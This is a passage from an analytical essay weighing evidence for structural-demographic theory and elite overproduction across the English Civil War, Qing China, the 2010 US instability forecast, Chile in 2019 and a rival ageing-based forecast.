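### Religion, the constitution and taxes

Most historians have instead explained the war as a conflict over religion and the king's powers. Puritans, who wanted a stricter and plainer Protestant church, believed that Charles and his bishops were leading England back towards Catholicism. Members of Parliament objected that he imprisoned opponents without trial, ruled without calling a Parliament from 1629 to 1640, and collected taxes in those years without their consent. People at the time said they were fighting about these things, so a theory that treats them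 as secondary needs good reasons.

Goldstone's main evidence is that the war divided regions, classes and even families, which he attributes to competition for favour at every level of the elite. These divisions are strong evidence against a war between classes, but much weaker evidence against a war over religion. Brothers from the same class and county could still disagree about bishops, so divided families are what one would expect if beliefs decided who fought for whom. Rivalry for office could also divide brothers, if one had a place at court and the other had been refused one. One could test these explanations by checking whether men who had failed to get offices were more likely to join Parliament than similar men who held them. The PSI cannot distinguish between the explanations, because it gives one number for the whole country.

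Goldstone also argues that no single religious or constitutional quarrel explains why so many different groups rose up. Presbyterians in Scotland rejected the English prayer book that Charles tried to impose. There were mass uprisings in Ireland and among farmers in the Lincolnshire fens, while London's apprentices, independent farmers and merchants in domestic trade supported Parliament. He is right that so much trouble at once suggests a common background. But the Scots started the crisis, and a surplus of English gentlemen can't explain what they did. Their rebellion forced Charles to pay for an army, and to get the money he had to call the Parliament that turned against him.

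SDT would treat the Scottish rebellion as a trigger. That is reasonable but incomplete. Religion played a larger role than a famine or a chance killing would have, because it set off the crisis and then also divided the country. When Parliament met in November 1640, few of its members defended the king's policies. A large royalist party formed only over the next two years, in disputes about the Church and about who should command the army. Competition for office had been intense for decades by then, so it is a poor explanation for why the split happened when it did.

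Goldstone has a better case on taxation. He points out that the king's difficulties came less from overspending than from traditional revenues that failed to grow with prices. In real terms, English people on the eve of the war paid about half as much tax per head as in the late fifteenth century. Goldstone can explain why such a lightly taxed country quarrelled so bitterly about taxes. The old taxes brought in so little that the king had to keep inventing new ones or going round Parliament. But this argument depends on population and prices, and would hold even if the gentry had not increased.

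He objects that the dates don't fit the constitutional explanation. If people fought the war for constitutional liberty, he asks in the 1993 letter, why did liberty nearly vanish between 1649 and 1688, and then arrive after a much smaller upheaval? He answers that elites under extreme pressure got civil war and dictatorship, and could agree on a settlement only after the pressure had fallen. This is an attractive explanation of the outcome, but we can infer little from it about motives, since people often fight for something and fail to get it.

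By 1990 many historians had stopped looking for deep causes. Stone's book on the war began in 1529 and covered a century of "preconditions" before reaching the quarrels of the 1630s. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, a younger generation led by Conrad Russell reacted against the assumption that so great an event must have long-term causes. These revisionists mainly blamed Charles's mistakes and factional quarrels. Worden writes in *Conrad Russell’s Civil War* that Russell had dominated the subject for fifteen years. Goldstone replied that pressures in the 1630s were so severe that almost any Parliament would have clashed with the king. That may be true, but earlier Parliaments had clashed with kings without a war.

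Stone, like Goldstone and unlike the revisionists, believed in long-term causes. In his reply to Goldstone's letter in The New York Review of Books, he repeated that the general argument was not unreasonable, but he rejected the PSI as "pseudo-scientific". He complained that readers had no idea how much weight Goldstone had given to each factor, or why. The complaint was partly justified. Goldstone did follow a formula, but it combines wages and prices with a score for royal bankruptcy that he assigned himself, and the history of one war cannot show whether he combined them correctly.

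The English records support the claim of a surplus of elites. The surplus grew before the war and shrank afterwards, and it probably made politics at court and in the counties more vicious. But the records don't show that having fewer gentlemen would have prevented the war if Charles, the Scots and the dispute over the Church had been the same.

### Examination candidates in Qing China

The Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864) killed more than 20 million people, making it the bloodiest civil war in recorded history. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan, another leader, had failed them five times. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) argues that frustrated men like these were one of three pressures that brought the dynasty down, along with poverty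 and government deficits. Turchin is a co-author.

China is a good place to look for elite overproduction because the government recruited most of its top administrators by examination. A candidate began with local examinations for the lowest degree, that of licentiate. He could then take the provincial examination and, if he passed, go to the capital for the metropolitan one. Success there led to the palace examination and the highest degree, the *jinshi*. For Orlandi and colleagues, the most powerful part of the elite consists of officials and degree holders. They give these figures for the metropolitan examination:

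| Year | Pass rate | Degrees awarded | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 6.2% | 154 | 2,500 |
| 1737 | 6.4% | 321 | 5,000 |
| 1742 | 5.2% | 310 | 5,993 |
| 1850 | 3.5% | 209 | 6,000 |
| 1890 | 5.5% | 328 | 6,000 |

Between 1691 and 1850, the number of candidates more than doubled and the pass rate fell from 6.2 to 3.5 per cent. This is an imperfect case of too many aspirants for too few positions, because nearly all the new candidates had arrived by 1742, more than a century before the Taiping Rebellion. The number of candidates then barely changed until 1850, although China's population at least doubled. The pass rate fell after 1742 because the government awarded a third fewer degrees.

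One possible reply is that the number of metropolitan candidates couldn't grow freely, because only men who had passed the provincial examination could enter and the government limited how many passed. Surplus candidates would then have accumulated at the provincial level, and there is some evidence that they did. In Beijing's provincial examination, 6,000 candidates competed in 1654, 10,000 in 1748 and 13,000 in 1874, and the pass rate fell from 4.6 to 1.8 per cent. In Shandong and Sichuan, the number of candidates tripled between the middle of the eighteenth century and the late nineteenth, with no increase in degrees. These provincial figures support the case for elite overproduction better than the metropolitan ones do, though the latest of them date from after the rebellion.

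Between 1820 and 1850 the government added to the surplus by selling more than 315,000 degrees to raise money. Orlandi and colleagues count fewer than 2,000 officials in 1840. Most buyers can't have expected one of these posts, and many probably wanted only the standing that a degree gave them. Even so, selling so many degrees encourages people to expect things the government can't give them. In this case the surplus clearly built up before the war.

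Men could also buy their way into office, and this became more common mainly as a result of the Taiping Rebellion. In 1764, 22 per cent of officials had purchased their positions and 73 per cent had come through the examinations. The share of purchasers was still only 29 per cent in 1840, but by 1871 it was 51 per cent, and the share from the examinations had fallen to 44 per cent. The government had sold offices during the war to pay its armies. The increase can therefore at most help to explain discontent among examination candidates in later years.

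We can't conclude much from the Taiping leaders' examination failures unless failed candidates were more likely to rebel than men of similar education who had never competed. At a pass rate of a few per cent, nearly every educated man in China without a post had failed an examination. Failure was also normal in the peaceful 1740s, when about 95 per cent of metropolitan candidates left without a degree.

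Hong's career shows that much besides exam failure was involved. He failed at the lowest level and so never became a licentiate. After one failure he fell ill and had visions. He later read a Christian tract and took the visions to mean that he was the younger brother of Jesus. He belonged to the Hakka, a minority in southern China who were often in conflict with their neighbours, and his early followers included many poor Hakka farmers, miners and charcoal burners. Failure may well have turned him against the system, but many thousands of men failed and very few founded a religion. His education still mattered, because it helped him write a doctrine and organise an army of people who mostly could not read.

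### Is the index measuring population twice?

Orlandi and colleagues had no yearly count of elites or candidates. They assumed that the number of possible candidates rises with the population, and measured elite mobilisation potential (EMP) as the number of people for each *jinshi* degree awarded. For MMP they used the number of people for each unit of farmland. If N is the population, A the area of farmland and J the number of top degrees awarded in a year, the index becomes:

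PSI = (N/A) × (N/J) × SFD = N² × SFD / (A × J)

The formula for the index therefore includes population twice. If farmland and degrees stay constant, tripling the population makes the index nine times as large, even if no more people want a degree. Farmland stayed nearly constant, at 1,036 million *mu* in 1600 and 1,050 million in 1812 (a *mu* was about 614 square metres). Land per head fell from nearly 8 *mu* to 2.9 in that time, almost entirely because the population grew. The number of top degrees fluctuated, but overall it was not much higher than under the previous dynasty, the Ming. For long stretches, the product of the first two factors is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the population.

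The assumption behind EMP also conflicts with the examination figures. If the number of candidates at the metropolitan examination had grown with the population, it would have at least doubled between 1742 and 1850, but it did not rise. The number of candidates tripled in Shandong and Sichuan, but between 1748 and 1874 it grew by less than a third in Beijing. Some families who wanted an official career may have given up before the first examination because the odds were so bad. Nobody has measured how many such families there were, though they might also qualify as frustrated.

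When the authors replaced land per head with an estimate of real wages, the results were much the same. Wages aren't defined in terms of population, so the finding that ordinary people grew poorer is probably not an artefact. The authors also report that the full index fits the record of rebellions better than any of its parts, alone or in combination. Farmland hardly changed, so MMP alone is nearly the same as population alone, and the index therefore fits better than population does. But there is no similar replacement for EMP, which the case for surplus elites depends on.

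The index may owe some of its success to SFD, which has two problems. First, wars are expensive, so a large rebellion causes a deficit, which raises the PSI. The Qing spent more than 290 million taels of silver on suppressing the Taiping alone. Second, Orlandi and colleagues define SFD so that it is negative when the government has a surplus. If they multiplied the index's other terms by these negative values, a larger population would lower the PSI in surplus years. To avoid this, they would have to shift the whole SFD series above zero, and the result would then partly depend on the size of the shift.

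### War, drought and famine

Other scholars have blamed the fall of the Qing on foreign powers or on the climate. To compare these explanations, Orlandi and colleagues used a list of 57 conflicts to count the years of internal war in each of 28 decades. A year with two rebellions under way counted twice. They compared this series with the PSI, the number of foreign wars, and the number of places that reported drought or famine.

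Only the PSI had a statistically significant relationship with internal war, and by itself it accounted for about half of the variation. The PSI from the decade before gave the best fit, which suggests that pressure built up before the rebellions. The other explanations also fit the early part of the period poorly. The Qing fought many foreign wars in the seventeenth century without losing control, and a severe drought in the 1720s came during a long period of peace.

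This is useful evidence that bad weather and foreign enemies weren't enough. It is weaker evidence for SDT, because the comparison gives the PSI some advantages. The paper fills gaps in the data with smooth curves that draw on later values, so the estimate for the 1840s may contain some information about the 1850s. Also, a rebellion that begins in one decade raises spending at once and may last into the next, so the deficit will seem to predict a war that had already started. The paper tries to correct for this by including the number of internal wars in the previous decade, but that removes only part of the problem, because the count treats all wars as equal while the deficit also reflects their size.

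This comparison didn't include population as a rival predictor to the PSI. Adding it would be the most useful change, because population makes up so much of the index. If population and deficits together predicted rebellions just as well, the elite component would add nothing to the prediction.

Drought and famine may also matter in a way that the test would tend to miss, because its regression looks for the same effect of famine in every decade. A famine might do far more harm when the state's granaries are depleted than when they are full. The Qing had a large system of public granaries, but these became less and less available from the 1780s. Orlandi and colleagues accept that disasters made the crisis worse, and suggest that a famine which began around 1850 helped to cause the Taiping Rebellion.

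The end of the dynasty fits the theory less well than the rebellions do. The PSI peaked around 1840–50, and the Qing survived the Taiping and several other enormous revolts. By 1890 the metropolitan pass rate was back to 5.5 per cent, the government had created extra posts, and the wars had reduced the population, but the dynasty still fell in 1911. The authors reply that relief came too late, and add that foreign defeats and increasingly independent military leaders finally brought the dynasty down. That may be right, but a theory that allows sixty years between the peak and the collapse doesn't do much to explain why the collapse came in 1911.

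### What happened when the examinations ended

In 1905 the Qing government abolished the examinations, which had existed for some 1,300 years, to replace them with modern schools. People who had prepared for them since childhood suddenly lost the usual route into the elite. In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, the economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia (2016) used the abolition to study what happens when a government takes away people's hopes of joining the elite.

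Bai and Jia compared 262 prefectures, the administrative districts between county and province. The government had set quotas for how many candidates from each prefecture could pass the entry-level examination, and some prefectures had much larger quotas for their population than others. People in the prefectures with larger quotas had a better chance of entering the elite, so they lost more when the examinations ended. Bai and Jia found that after 1905 these people were more likely to join revolutionary groups, and that their prefectures were more likely to have uprisings in 1911, the year the revolution began.

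Places with large quotas might have differed in other ways, such as being richer or better educated. Bai and Jia therefore also used differences in quotas that they could trace to a prefecture's number of small rivers and to its examination results before the quota system existed. Neither should have had much direct effect on who became a revolutionary in 1905, and the result held up. Bai and Jia also found that students who had gone to Japan, where many encountered revolutionary ideas, contributed to the revolution, so lost careers were not the only cause.

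The study is much better evidence of cause and effect than the PSI, because it follows many places through the same sudden change. But it is evidence about blocked advancement, and only indirectly about too many aspirants. The abolition removed the positions aspirants were aiming for without adding any aspirants. If a surplus of low-level graduates were enough to cause revolt, the prefectures with large quotas should have been more rebellious before 1905 too, since they produced more licentiates for each higher degree. But the difference Bai and Jia found appeared after the abolition.

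A defender of SDT can answer that removing positions raises the ratio of aspirants to positions just as adding aspirants does. That's true, and the number of aspirants also matters in Bai and Jia's account, because where more people had been hoping for a career, more people lost the prospect of one. Still, the cause here was a government decision that had its effect within six years and had nothing to do with the slow population growth that drives elite overproduction in SDT. The examinations had disappointed the great majority of candidates for centuries, and most of those men had remained loyal or at least quiet, presumably in part because they could always try again.

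### Quiet periods and the list of crises

Two wars can't establish a general theory, even if it fits both well. For wider support, Goldstone points to the quiet periods, roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760, when populations in Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China hardly grew. He attributes the slow growth to the gradual recovery from the Black Death in the earlier period, and to harsh weather and new waves of disease in the later one.

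The pattern is less clean than this summary suggests. Turchin and Nefedov estimate that England's population was already growing by about 1 per cent a year between the 1520s and the 1540s. Goldstone himself reported in a 1988 article that the population of Asia Minor rose by 50 to 70 per cent between 1500 and 1570. China grew from about 125 million people in 1700 to 200 million in 1766, in the middle of its most peaceful century. The quiet periods also included conflicts, with the Wars of the Roses in the earlier one and a major revolt against the Qing, which ended in 1681, in the later one.

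Goldstone could reply that growth is harmless while there is spare land, and that these populations were recovering from earlier losses or expanding into new territory. This is consistent with the theory, which is about population relative to resources. But then simply comparing growth with no growth isn't the right test. One would have to measure the pressure on resources in each country, which is much harder than looking up a population figure.

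Turchin and Korotayev conclude that a growing number of case studies support the theory well. They list nineteen crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and two broader surveys. However, fifteen of the nineteen cases come from three books by Goldstone, Turchin and Nefedov. Almost all of them are also places where a crisis is known to have happened. Such cases can show that pressure was high before breakdowns, but not how often it was high without one, so they can't establish how much pressure raises the risk of a breakdown.

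One country on the list, Britain, did avoid revolution. Its population grew quickly in the early nineteenth century, and on Goldstone's theory the pressure should have continued after the political reforms of 1832. Donagh Davis and Kevin Feeney argued that emigration to Britain's current and former colonies relieved the pressure, and Goldstone agreed that he had given emigration too little weight. The correction is plausible and improves the theory, but it came after the prediction had failed, so Britain can't count as a success for the original version.

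Turchin and Korotayev admit that the earliest tests had "an element of circularity", because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory. They argue that most later studies avoid the problem by using new data. They call this retrodiction, which means predicting a fact about the past that the theorist doesn't yet know. Geologists and astronomers rely on the method too, since they can't rerun the past either. If a theory predicts that elite incomes fell before a revolt, and someone later finds account books showing that they did, the finding supports the theory.

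This works only if the researcher cannot adjust the test to fit the known answer. Researchers already know when crises such as the French Revolution broke out, and their measures change from case to case. Goldstone used real wages for England, Orlandi and colleagues used farmland for China, and Turchin used wages relative to output per head for the United States. Competition among elites is measured by university enrolments in one country and by top degrees per head in another. Each choice has good reasons behind it, because the countries and their records differ, but a researcher who can choose among several reasonable measures is likely to find one that fits. The dates of the cycles also vary between studies. In *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles*, the cycle that includes the Civil War ends in 1690, forty years earlier than in Turchin and Nefedov's version. A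 stricter test would fix the measures in advance and apply them to a large sample of countries and periods, chosen without regard to whether a crisis followed.

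## Does the theory explain unrest in modern democracies?

In February 2010 *Nature* published a short letter in which Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. He made this forecast before anyone knew the outcome, and at a time when unrest in rich democracies had been declining for decades, whereas the cases of England and China can only show that SDT fits events historians already knew about.

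### What the forecast said

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020), Turchin recalls that people at his talks on past empires kept asking where their own country was in the cycle, so around 2006 he began collecting American data. By early 2010 he had a working model, and its results for the United States scared him. His 2010 letter had no room for equations, so readers had only a prose account until he published the details three years later.

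Mauldin (2020) reprints most of the letter in *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago*. Turchin pointed to stagnant or falling real wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, too many young graduates with advanced degrees, and rapidly rising public debt. He added that America could be due for another of the spikes in instability that occur about every fifty years, that a long economic wave was turning downwards, and that the number of people in their twenties would grow rapidly. He concluded that "all these cycles look set to peak in the years around 2020."

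In the letter, Turchin gave a direction, a region, a decade and a rough date for the peak. He didn't specify the size of the increase, the kinds of event, their triggers, a probability or a result that would count as a failure. Later accounts made the forecast sound more definite. Chan (2020), in *Time*, described it as a prediction of "major social upheaval", which is much harder to satisfy than "growing instability".

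Some of the letter's reasoning also had little to do with SDT. The letter offers a fifty-year cycle as a reason to expect trouble around 2020, though the model behind the letter may have left the cycle out, as Turchin and Korotayev say. The letter's point about young people didn't hold up well either, as Georgescu notes that the share of Americans in their twenties has stagnated over the last two decades.

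### Counting demonstrations and riots

To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used an archive of yearly counts of political events in more than 200 countries. They chose demonstrations, which are peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies, and riots, which are violent demonstrations or clashes involving more than 100. The archive also covers revolutions and purges, but these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

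In the United States both counts peaked in the late 1960s, then fell and stayed low until 2010. Between 2010 and 2018, when the data end, they rose about tenfold. Britain, France, Italy and Spain had earlier peaks at various dates (the early 1980s in Britain) and similar rises after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In a postscript they treat the killing as a trigger and point out that the forecast was for the whole decade, not for any one year.

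The forecast succeeded where extending the trend of the previous thirty years would have failed. Turchin and Korotayev give the example of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in a 2011 book that violence was declining in both the long and the short run. But the forecast was less risky than it looks. By 2010 the counts were so low that they could hardly fall further, so a forecaster with no theory might also have predicted a rise.

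The counts are also open to question because the archive relies partly on newspapers, so a change in what newspapers report could look like a change in unrest. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a second American database and found similar broad trends, but that comparison stops in 2010, at the start of the decade they were testing. A tenfold rise is probably too large to be only a matter of reporting, but its exact size is doubtful.

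The new unrest was also milder than the old. After 2010 Americans held about five peaceful demonstrations for every riot, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. SDT is mainly about collective violence, and Turchin's earlier database, summarised on his web page *Age of Discord II*, includes only events in which at least one person died. A peaceful march is weak evidence that a country is heading for breakdown, and in some countries it is a sign that people still expect the government to listen.

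The counts can't show why unrest rose. Turchin and Korotayev had complete models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest rose in all five countries at about the same time. If each country had its own slow build-up of surplus elites and public debt, it would be odd for unrest to rise in all of them at once. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media, would explain the timing more easily. SDT could still explain why people were ready to protest, but the five countries would then be closer to one success for the theory than to five. Turchin and Korotayev concede that modern countries are too interconnected to be independent cases.

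### Was there a surplus of American elites?

A successful forecast supports the theory only if the pressures it describes existed. Turchin and Korotayev calculated the number of American elites from wages instead of counting them, so the evidence for a surplus of elites has to come from elsewhere.

On his website, Turchin combines three measures that go back to 1780: the size of the largest fortunes relative to the median income, the cost of an elite education relative to the median income, and the distance between the parties in Congress. All three were high around 1900, low in the middle of the twentieth century and high again by 2010, when the series end. He plots them against a second curve for the well-being of ordinary people and finds that the two are near mirror images. He considers this notable because the curves are based on separate indicators.

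They are less separate than he suggests. Two of the three elite measures have the median income in the denominator, so they rise whenever ordinary incomes stagnate, even if nothing changes among the elites. Wages are presumably also one of the measures of well-being, so some of the mirror image follows from how the measures are calculated. The elite measures are also indirect. We can't infer from a few enormous fortunes how many rich people want to be senators, and parties can drift apart over race, religion or abortion without any shortage of offices.

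Lawyers are a better group to look at because they can be counted and so many American politicians trained in law. The United States had about 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and about 4 in 2010. Starting salaries also split into two groups, which is stronger evidence than the increase in numbers, since that could just mean that the country needed more lawyers. A minority of law graduates start on very high pay at large firms, most of the others start on modest salaries, and few earn anything in between. People with the same degree, and often the same debts, end up in very different positions, which is close to competition among aspirants in SDT's sense.

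However, the trend had turned by the time unrest began to rise. Georgescu found that the number of law students relative to the population stayed roughly level until 2009 and then fell. The average income of new law graduates dropped after the financial crisis to 75 per cent of its earlier level in 2011, but had risen to 154 per cent by 2019. A defender could reply that lawyers work for forty years, so a surplus takes a long time to clear, and that an average can rise because the top firms pay more. Both points are fair, but the pressure on new lawyers was easing through most of the decade in question, which weakens the case for treating lawyers as the warning sign.

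### Measured elites in place of calculated ones

Georgescu, an economist at the European Central Bank, ran the most thorough independent test of the theory on a modern country. She drew three predictions from Turchin's work and checked them against American data. First, a surplus of workers should lower relative wages. Second, low wages should raise the number of elites, while elite incomes rise and then fall. Third, the resulting surplus of elites should raise the Political Stress Indicator (PSI).

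Her wage estimates came from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and place of birth. Between 1980 and 2016, automation accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in real wages across these groups, and labour supply for about 11 per cent. Machines and computers replaced people in routine work, such as assembly and record-keeping, and raised the demand for people who solve problems. Trade with China after 2001 eliminated another 2 to 2.5 million manufacturing jobs. Weaker unions also mattered, but their estimated effect is much smaller after allowing for automation.

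The 63 per cent figure concerns why some groups did better than others, but the PSI depends on how far a typical worker's pay has lagged behind output. Georgescu also cites a more relevant figure, which is that automation explains about half of the fall in labour's share of output over the same years.

Turchin can answer part of this. His version for industrial countries allows for several causes of a labour surplus, and automation could be one more, because a machine that takes over a job reduces the demand for workers. This reply keeps the link between low wages and unrest, but if automation can produce the same surplus as population growth, a long-run cycle driven by births has no obvious place in the explanation. A government that wanted to raise wages would then start with training or taxes rather than the number of workers.

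The more damaging results concern the elites. Georgescu replaced the calculated elite variables with figures from the census and from law schools.

| | In the model | In Georgescu's data |
|---|---|---|
| Elite numbers | Rise | Households with over $150,000 a year (2020 dollars) become more common; law students level off, then decline |
| Elite income | Peaks around 1987, then falls steeply | The richest fifth's share of income rises steadily |
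| PSI | Climbs steeply after 2010 | Flat with census figures; mostly flat, with a peak in 2010, with law-school figures |

With the census figures, the PSI stays flat because rising elite incomes lower the index, and this effect outweighs the growth in elite numbers. So the steep rise after 2010, the basis for saying that the model predicted the decade's unrest, depends on a fall in elite incomes that nobody measured, and those incomes seem to have risen.

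Georgescu's measures aren't ideal either. The richest fifth is a fixed proportion, so its share of income can't show whether a growing elite is dividing its money among more people. It also includes many teachers and nurses with working spouses, who hardly hold power in Turchin's sense. The number of households earning more than $150,000 rises in a growing economy even if nobody's relative position changes. A fair test would define the elite by one rule and then follow both its size and its average income. Without such a test, Georgescu has shown only that Turchin and Korotayev's index lacked evidence of an elite surplus, not that there was no surplus.

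Finally, she tested how well the other variables predict the yearly number of American demonstrations. She had to leave out the calculated elite variables because they add almost no information beyond the relative wage. The relative wage, public debt, distrust of government and the share of people in their twenties together explained only about 18 per cent of the variance, and she concludes that the model isn't much use for forecasting. This particular figure doesn't count much against SDT, though. The number of demonstrations jumps from year to year for many reasons, while the pressures change slowly, so even a correct theory of the pressures would leave most of the yearly variation unexplained.

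Georgescu also doubts that American debt measures the weakness of the state. Investors treat it as a safe asset, and the cost of borrowing fell from 1980 onwards while the debt grew. The share of Americans who wanted to make cutting the deficit a top priority fell from 72 per cent in 2013 to 48 per cent in 2019, although the debt was larger by then. She thinks what is left of the PSI mostly measures inequality, which she accepts may well have contributed to the unrest.

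Turchin doesn't seem to have answered Georgescu directly, but he has answered a related charge from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wondered whether Turchin had chosen the data series that suited him. In *Why theory is important*, Turchin replies that his variables follow from the theory, and that it makes no difference if some other series, such as treasury bonds, behaves differently. This is a reasonable answer to Alexander, but it doesn't help against Georgescu, because she looked up elite numbers and elite incomes, which are the theory's own central variables.

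### Who counts as elite?

Georgescu used two measures of elite numbers, well-off households and law students, and they gave different trends. SDT does not say which group to count, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks this vagueness makes the theory seem to work. In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, he distinguishes two claims that he believes Turchin confuses. One is about a broad elite, defined by income or wealth, which Turchin often extends to everyone with a degree. The other is about a narrow elite of people in rare posts, such as elected office. Francis Fukuyama had made a similar complaint in a review of *End Times*. He wrote that Turchin finds elite overproduction in so many periods because he has "a flexible definition" of the elite, which is sometimes the top 1 per cent of earners, sometimes the top 10, and sometimes any professional with a degree.

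Mounk disputes the broad claim, arguing that American graduates are doing well. Median household income was $80,610 overall, $117,600 for those with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree. About 5 per cent of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed. Half of new graduates start in jobs that don't require a degree, but he cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis showing that such underemployment is no more common than three decades ago.

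He contrasts this with South Korea, where literacy rose from 22 to 88 per cent between 1945 and 1970. In 1960 its law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could take, and most college graduates could not find work that matched their education. He considers this a real surplus, and agrees that such a surplus can destabilise a country.

His figures are from about 2024, so they don't show how graduates have fared since AI began to affect the jobs they apply for. They also compare graduates with other Americans, whereas graduates may judge their lives by what they expected when they borrowed for a degree. But the figures make it hard to argue that graduates as a class were growing poorer during the 2010s, the period Turchin's forecast covered.

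Mounk answers the narrow claim by arguing that there have always been more would-be poets, actors and professors than places for them, and that most of those who fail can find decent work in another field. He accepts that permanent jobs for historians have become much harder to get, since the number of advertised posts collapsed after 2008 while universities kept awarding doctorates. But the ratio of posts to doctorates was about as bad in the 1970s and then improved for decades, which doesn't match Turchin's view that American elite competition has been getting worse since the 1970s. Mounk also attributes the biggest changes in American politics to Steve Bannon and Kash Patel, two allies of Donald Trump, and to the working-class voters who turned to Trump, rather than to failed academics.

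This last argument is weaker than the rest. Trump himself was a rich man who had never held public office and ran against the established leaders of both parties, which fairly describes a counter-elite. *Ages of Discord*, Turchin's 2016 book, claims that the country had four times as many multimillionaires as forty years earlier. The number of seats in Congress had not changed. If a constant fraction of very rich people want political power, more of them were competing for each seat. This seems to me the most plausible version of the American case, but it is about a few thousand wealthy people and has little to do with graduates.

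Turchin has recently applied the idea to graduates again. *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, a list of his writing, summarises two essays from late 2025 on Zohran Mamdani, the socialist who was elected mayor of New York. Turchin argues that Mamdani won largely thanks to young people with degrees who earn just enough to get by. This fits Mounk's broad elite. The theory is now used to explain both Trump, through rich outsiders, and Mamdani, through poor graduates. Both explanations could be right, but if either group counts, supporting examples will usually be easy to find.

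Researchers can use different measures for different countries, but within one ratio, the aspirants counted have to be candidates for the positions counted. If the aspirants are everyone with a degree and the positions are seats in the Senate, every country that expands its universities has a growing surplus, whether or not anyone is disappointed. It makes more sense to compare law graduates with legal jobs, or history doctorates with posts for historians. Such comparisons tend to show shortages of candidates in some fields and surpluses in others, and Mounk points out that American medicine and aviation are short of qualified people.

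Mounk has a similar complaint about what counts as instability. Turchin's model of the northern states before the Civil War shows pressure rising through the 1850s, but in his own data for those states, riots and similar events peaked around 1825 to 1835 and then declined. A civil war did follow in 1861, so riots may be a poor measure of the danger. If so, there is also reason for caution about the counts of riots and demonstrations that Turchin and Korotayev used to confirm the 2010 forecast.

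The definition also matters for policy. In the 2010 letter, Turchin advised the United States not to expand higher education beyond the economy's ability to absorb graduates. Georgescu objects that for most of the period since 1850 employers have wanted more skills than the workforce could supply, and that a cap on graduates would worsen inequality. Turchin was speaking against restrictions on access to university by October 2026, when *Le Monde* reported on French sociologists who reject the idea of elite overproduction.

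### Chile in 2019

Chile looks like a better case for the theory. In October 2019 a protest by school students in Santiago grew into the largest upheaval since the return of democracy. There were 3,300 protest actions in three months, nine times as many as in the whole previous decade. Economists had long praised the country as a model. Real income per head had doubled in twenty-five years and the poverty rate had dropped from 38.6 to about 8 per cent, so a theory based only on absolute poverty would have predicted calm.

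Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezed from the top*, calculated the PSI for Chile from 1938 to 2019. They improved on the American version by counting the elite, which they defined as anyone earning more than the average income of the top 5 per cent of earners. This group made up between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent of the people in their data. They used the share of money that Chileans keep in banks instead of in cash as a stand-in for trust. The index was rising before each of the country's three major crises: the coup of 1973, the protests against the dictatorship in the 1980s and the upheaval of 2019.

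Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues also let the data decide how much each factor should count, something Turchin had suggested but not done. They raised each factor to its own power and looked for the powers that best matched the record of unrest:

PSI = SFD^0.54 × MMP^0.36 × EMP^0.07

With these powers, doubling state fiscal distress (SFD) raises the index by 45 per cent, doubling mass mobilisation potential (MMP) raises it by 28 per cent, and doubling elite mobilisation potential (EMP) raises it by only 5 per cent. The EMP term was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), so the data are compatible with it having no effect.

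Dropping elites from the model altogether hardly changed the fit, which went from 0.55 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises needless terms, was slightly better without elites (−69.2 against −67.9, where lower is better). Yet the paper concludes that elite overproduction was one of the main drivers of instability in Chile. Its estimates support the importance of government finances and popular discontent much more than that of elites.

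Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues have one argument for the role of elites that these estimates would miss. Elite pressure rose before 1973 and 2019, when the political system changed or began to, but fell in the 1980s, when people protested in large numbers and the regime survived. Perhaps poverty and debt lead people to protest, and divisions among elites determine whether the protests change the political system. Goldstone distinguished revolutions from lesser revolts in the same way. With three crises, this is only a suggestion, and they say it is too early to draw a conclusion.

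The index of unrest also can't show that one period was worse than another. To make different times comparable, it splits the years into the old republic, the dictatorship and the restored democracy, and divides the number of events of each kind in a year by the total for that kind in the same period. Each period therefore gets nearly the same total instability, however calm or violent it was. The dictatorship's average comes out high because it lasted only about sixteen years. The index can still show when in each period the trouble came, but it was always likely to have a peak in each.

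### A rival forecast

The theory would be more convincing if it outperformed a rival, but few rivals have been stated in a form that allows a comparison. In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025) forecast trouble from ageing populations. As the working-age share of the population shrinks, tax revenue falls and pension and health care costs rise. Between 2010 and 2050, the share of people aged 15 to 64 is expected to fall by about 15 percentage points in China, 4 in the United States, and 2 in Sweden and India.

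They conclude that China is heading for a fiscal crisis and that India will probably need more tax revenue. They expect Sweden and the United States to remain stable, though the United States may need the political will to pay for its pensions. They extend the last three years of each government's revenue and spending in a straight line and then reason about the effects of ageing. They also gave their data to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which made similar projections, but these add little independent support because they extrapolate from the same figures.

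Zeng and colleagues leave education out. They argue that groups with high status and low pay have long existed without causing political instability. The examination candidates and revolutionaries of late Qing China are a fairly obvious counterexample. They also point out that the share of Chinese adults with higher education is rising steeply, so Turchin's theory implies that China should face serious trouble too. A crisis in China would therefore do little to distinguish between the two forecasts unless one could see whether angry graduates or unpaid pensions came first.

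The United States is the better test, since Turchin expects turmoil there and Zeng and colleagues expect stability. But they would have to agree on what those terms mean, because otherwise both forecasts could come true. Turchin regards Trump's rise as part of a crisis, while Zeng and colleagues call populism a gradual political shift and use "stability" mostly to mean that the government can pay its bills.

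### The state of the evidence in 2026

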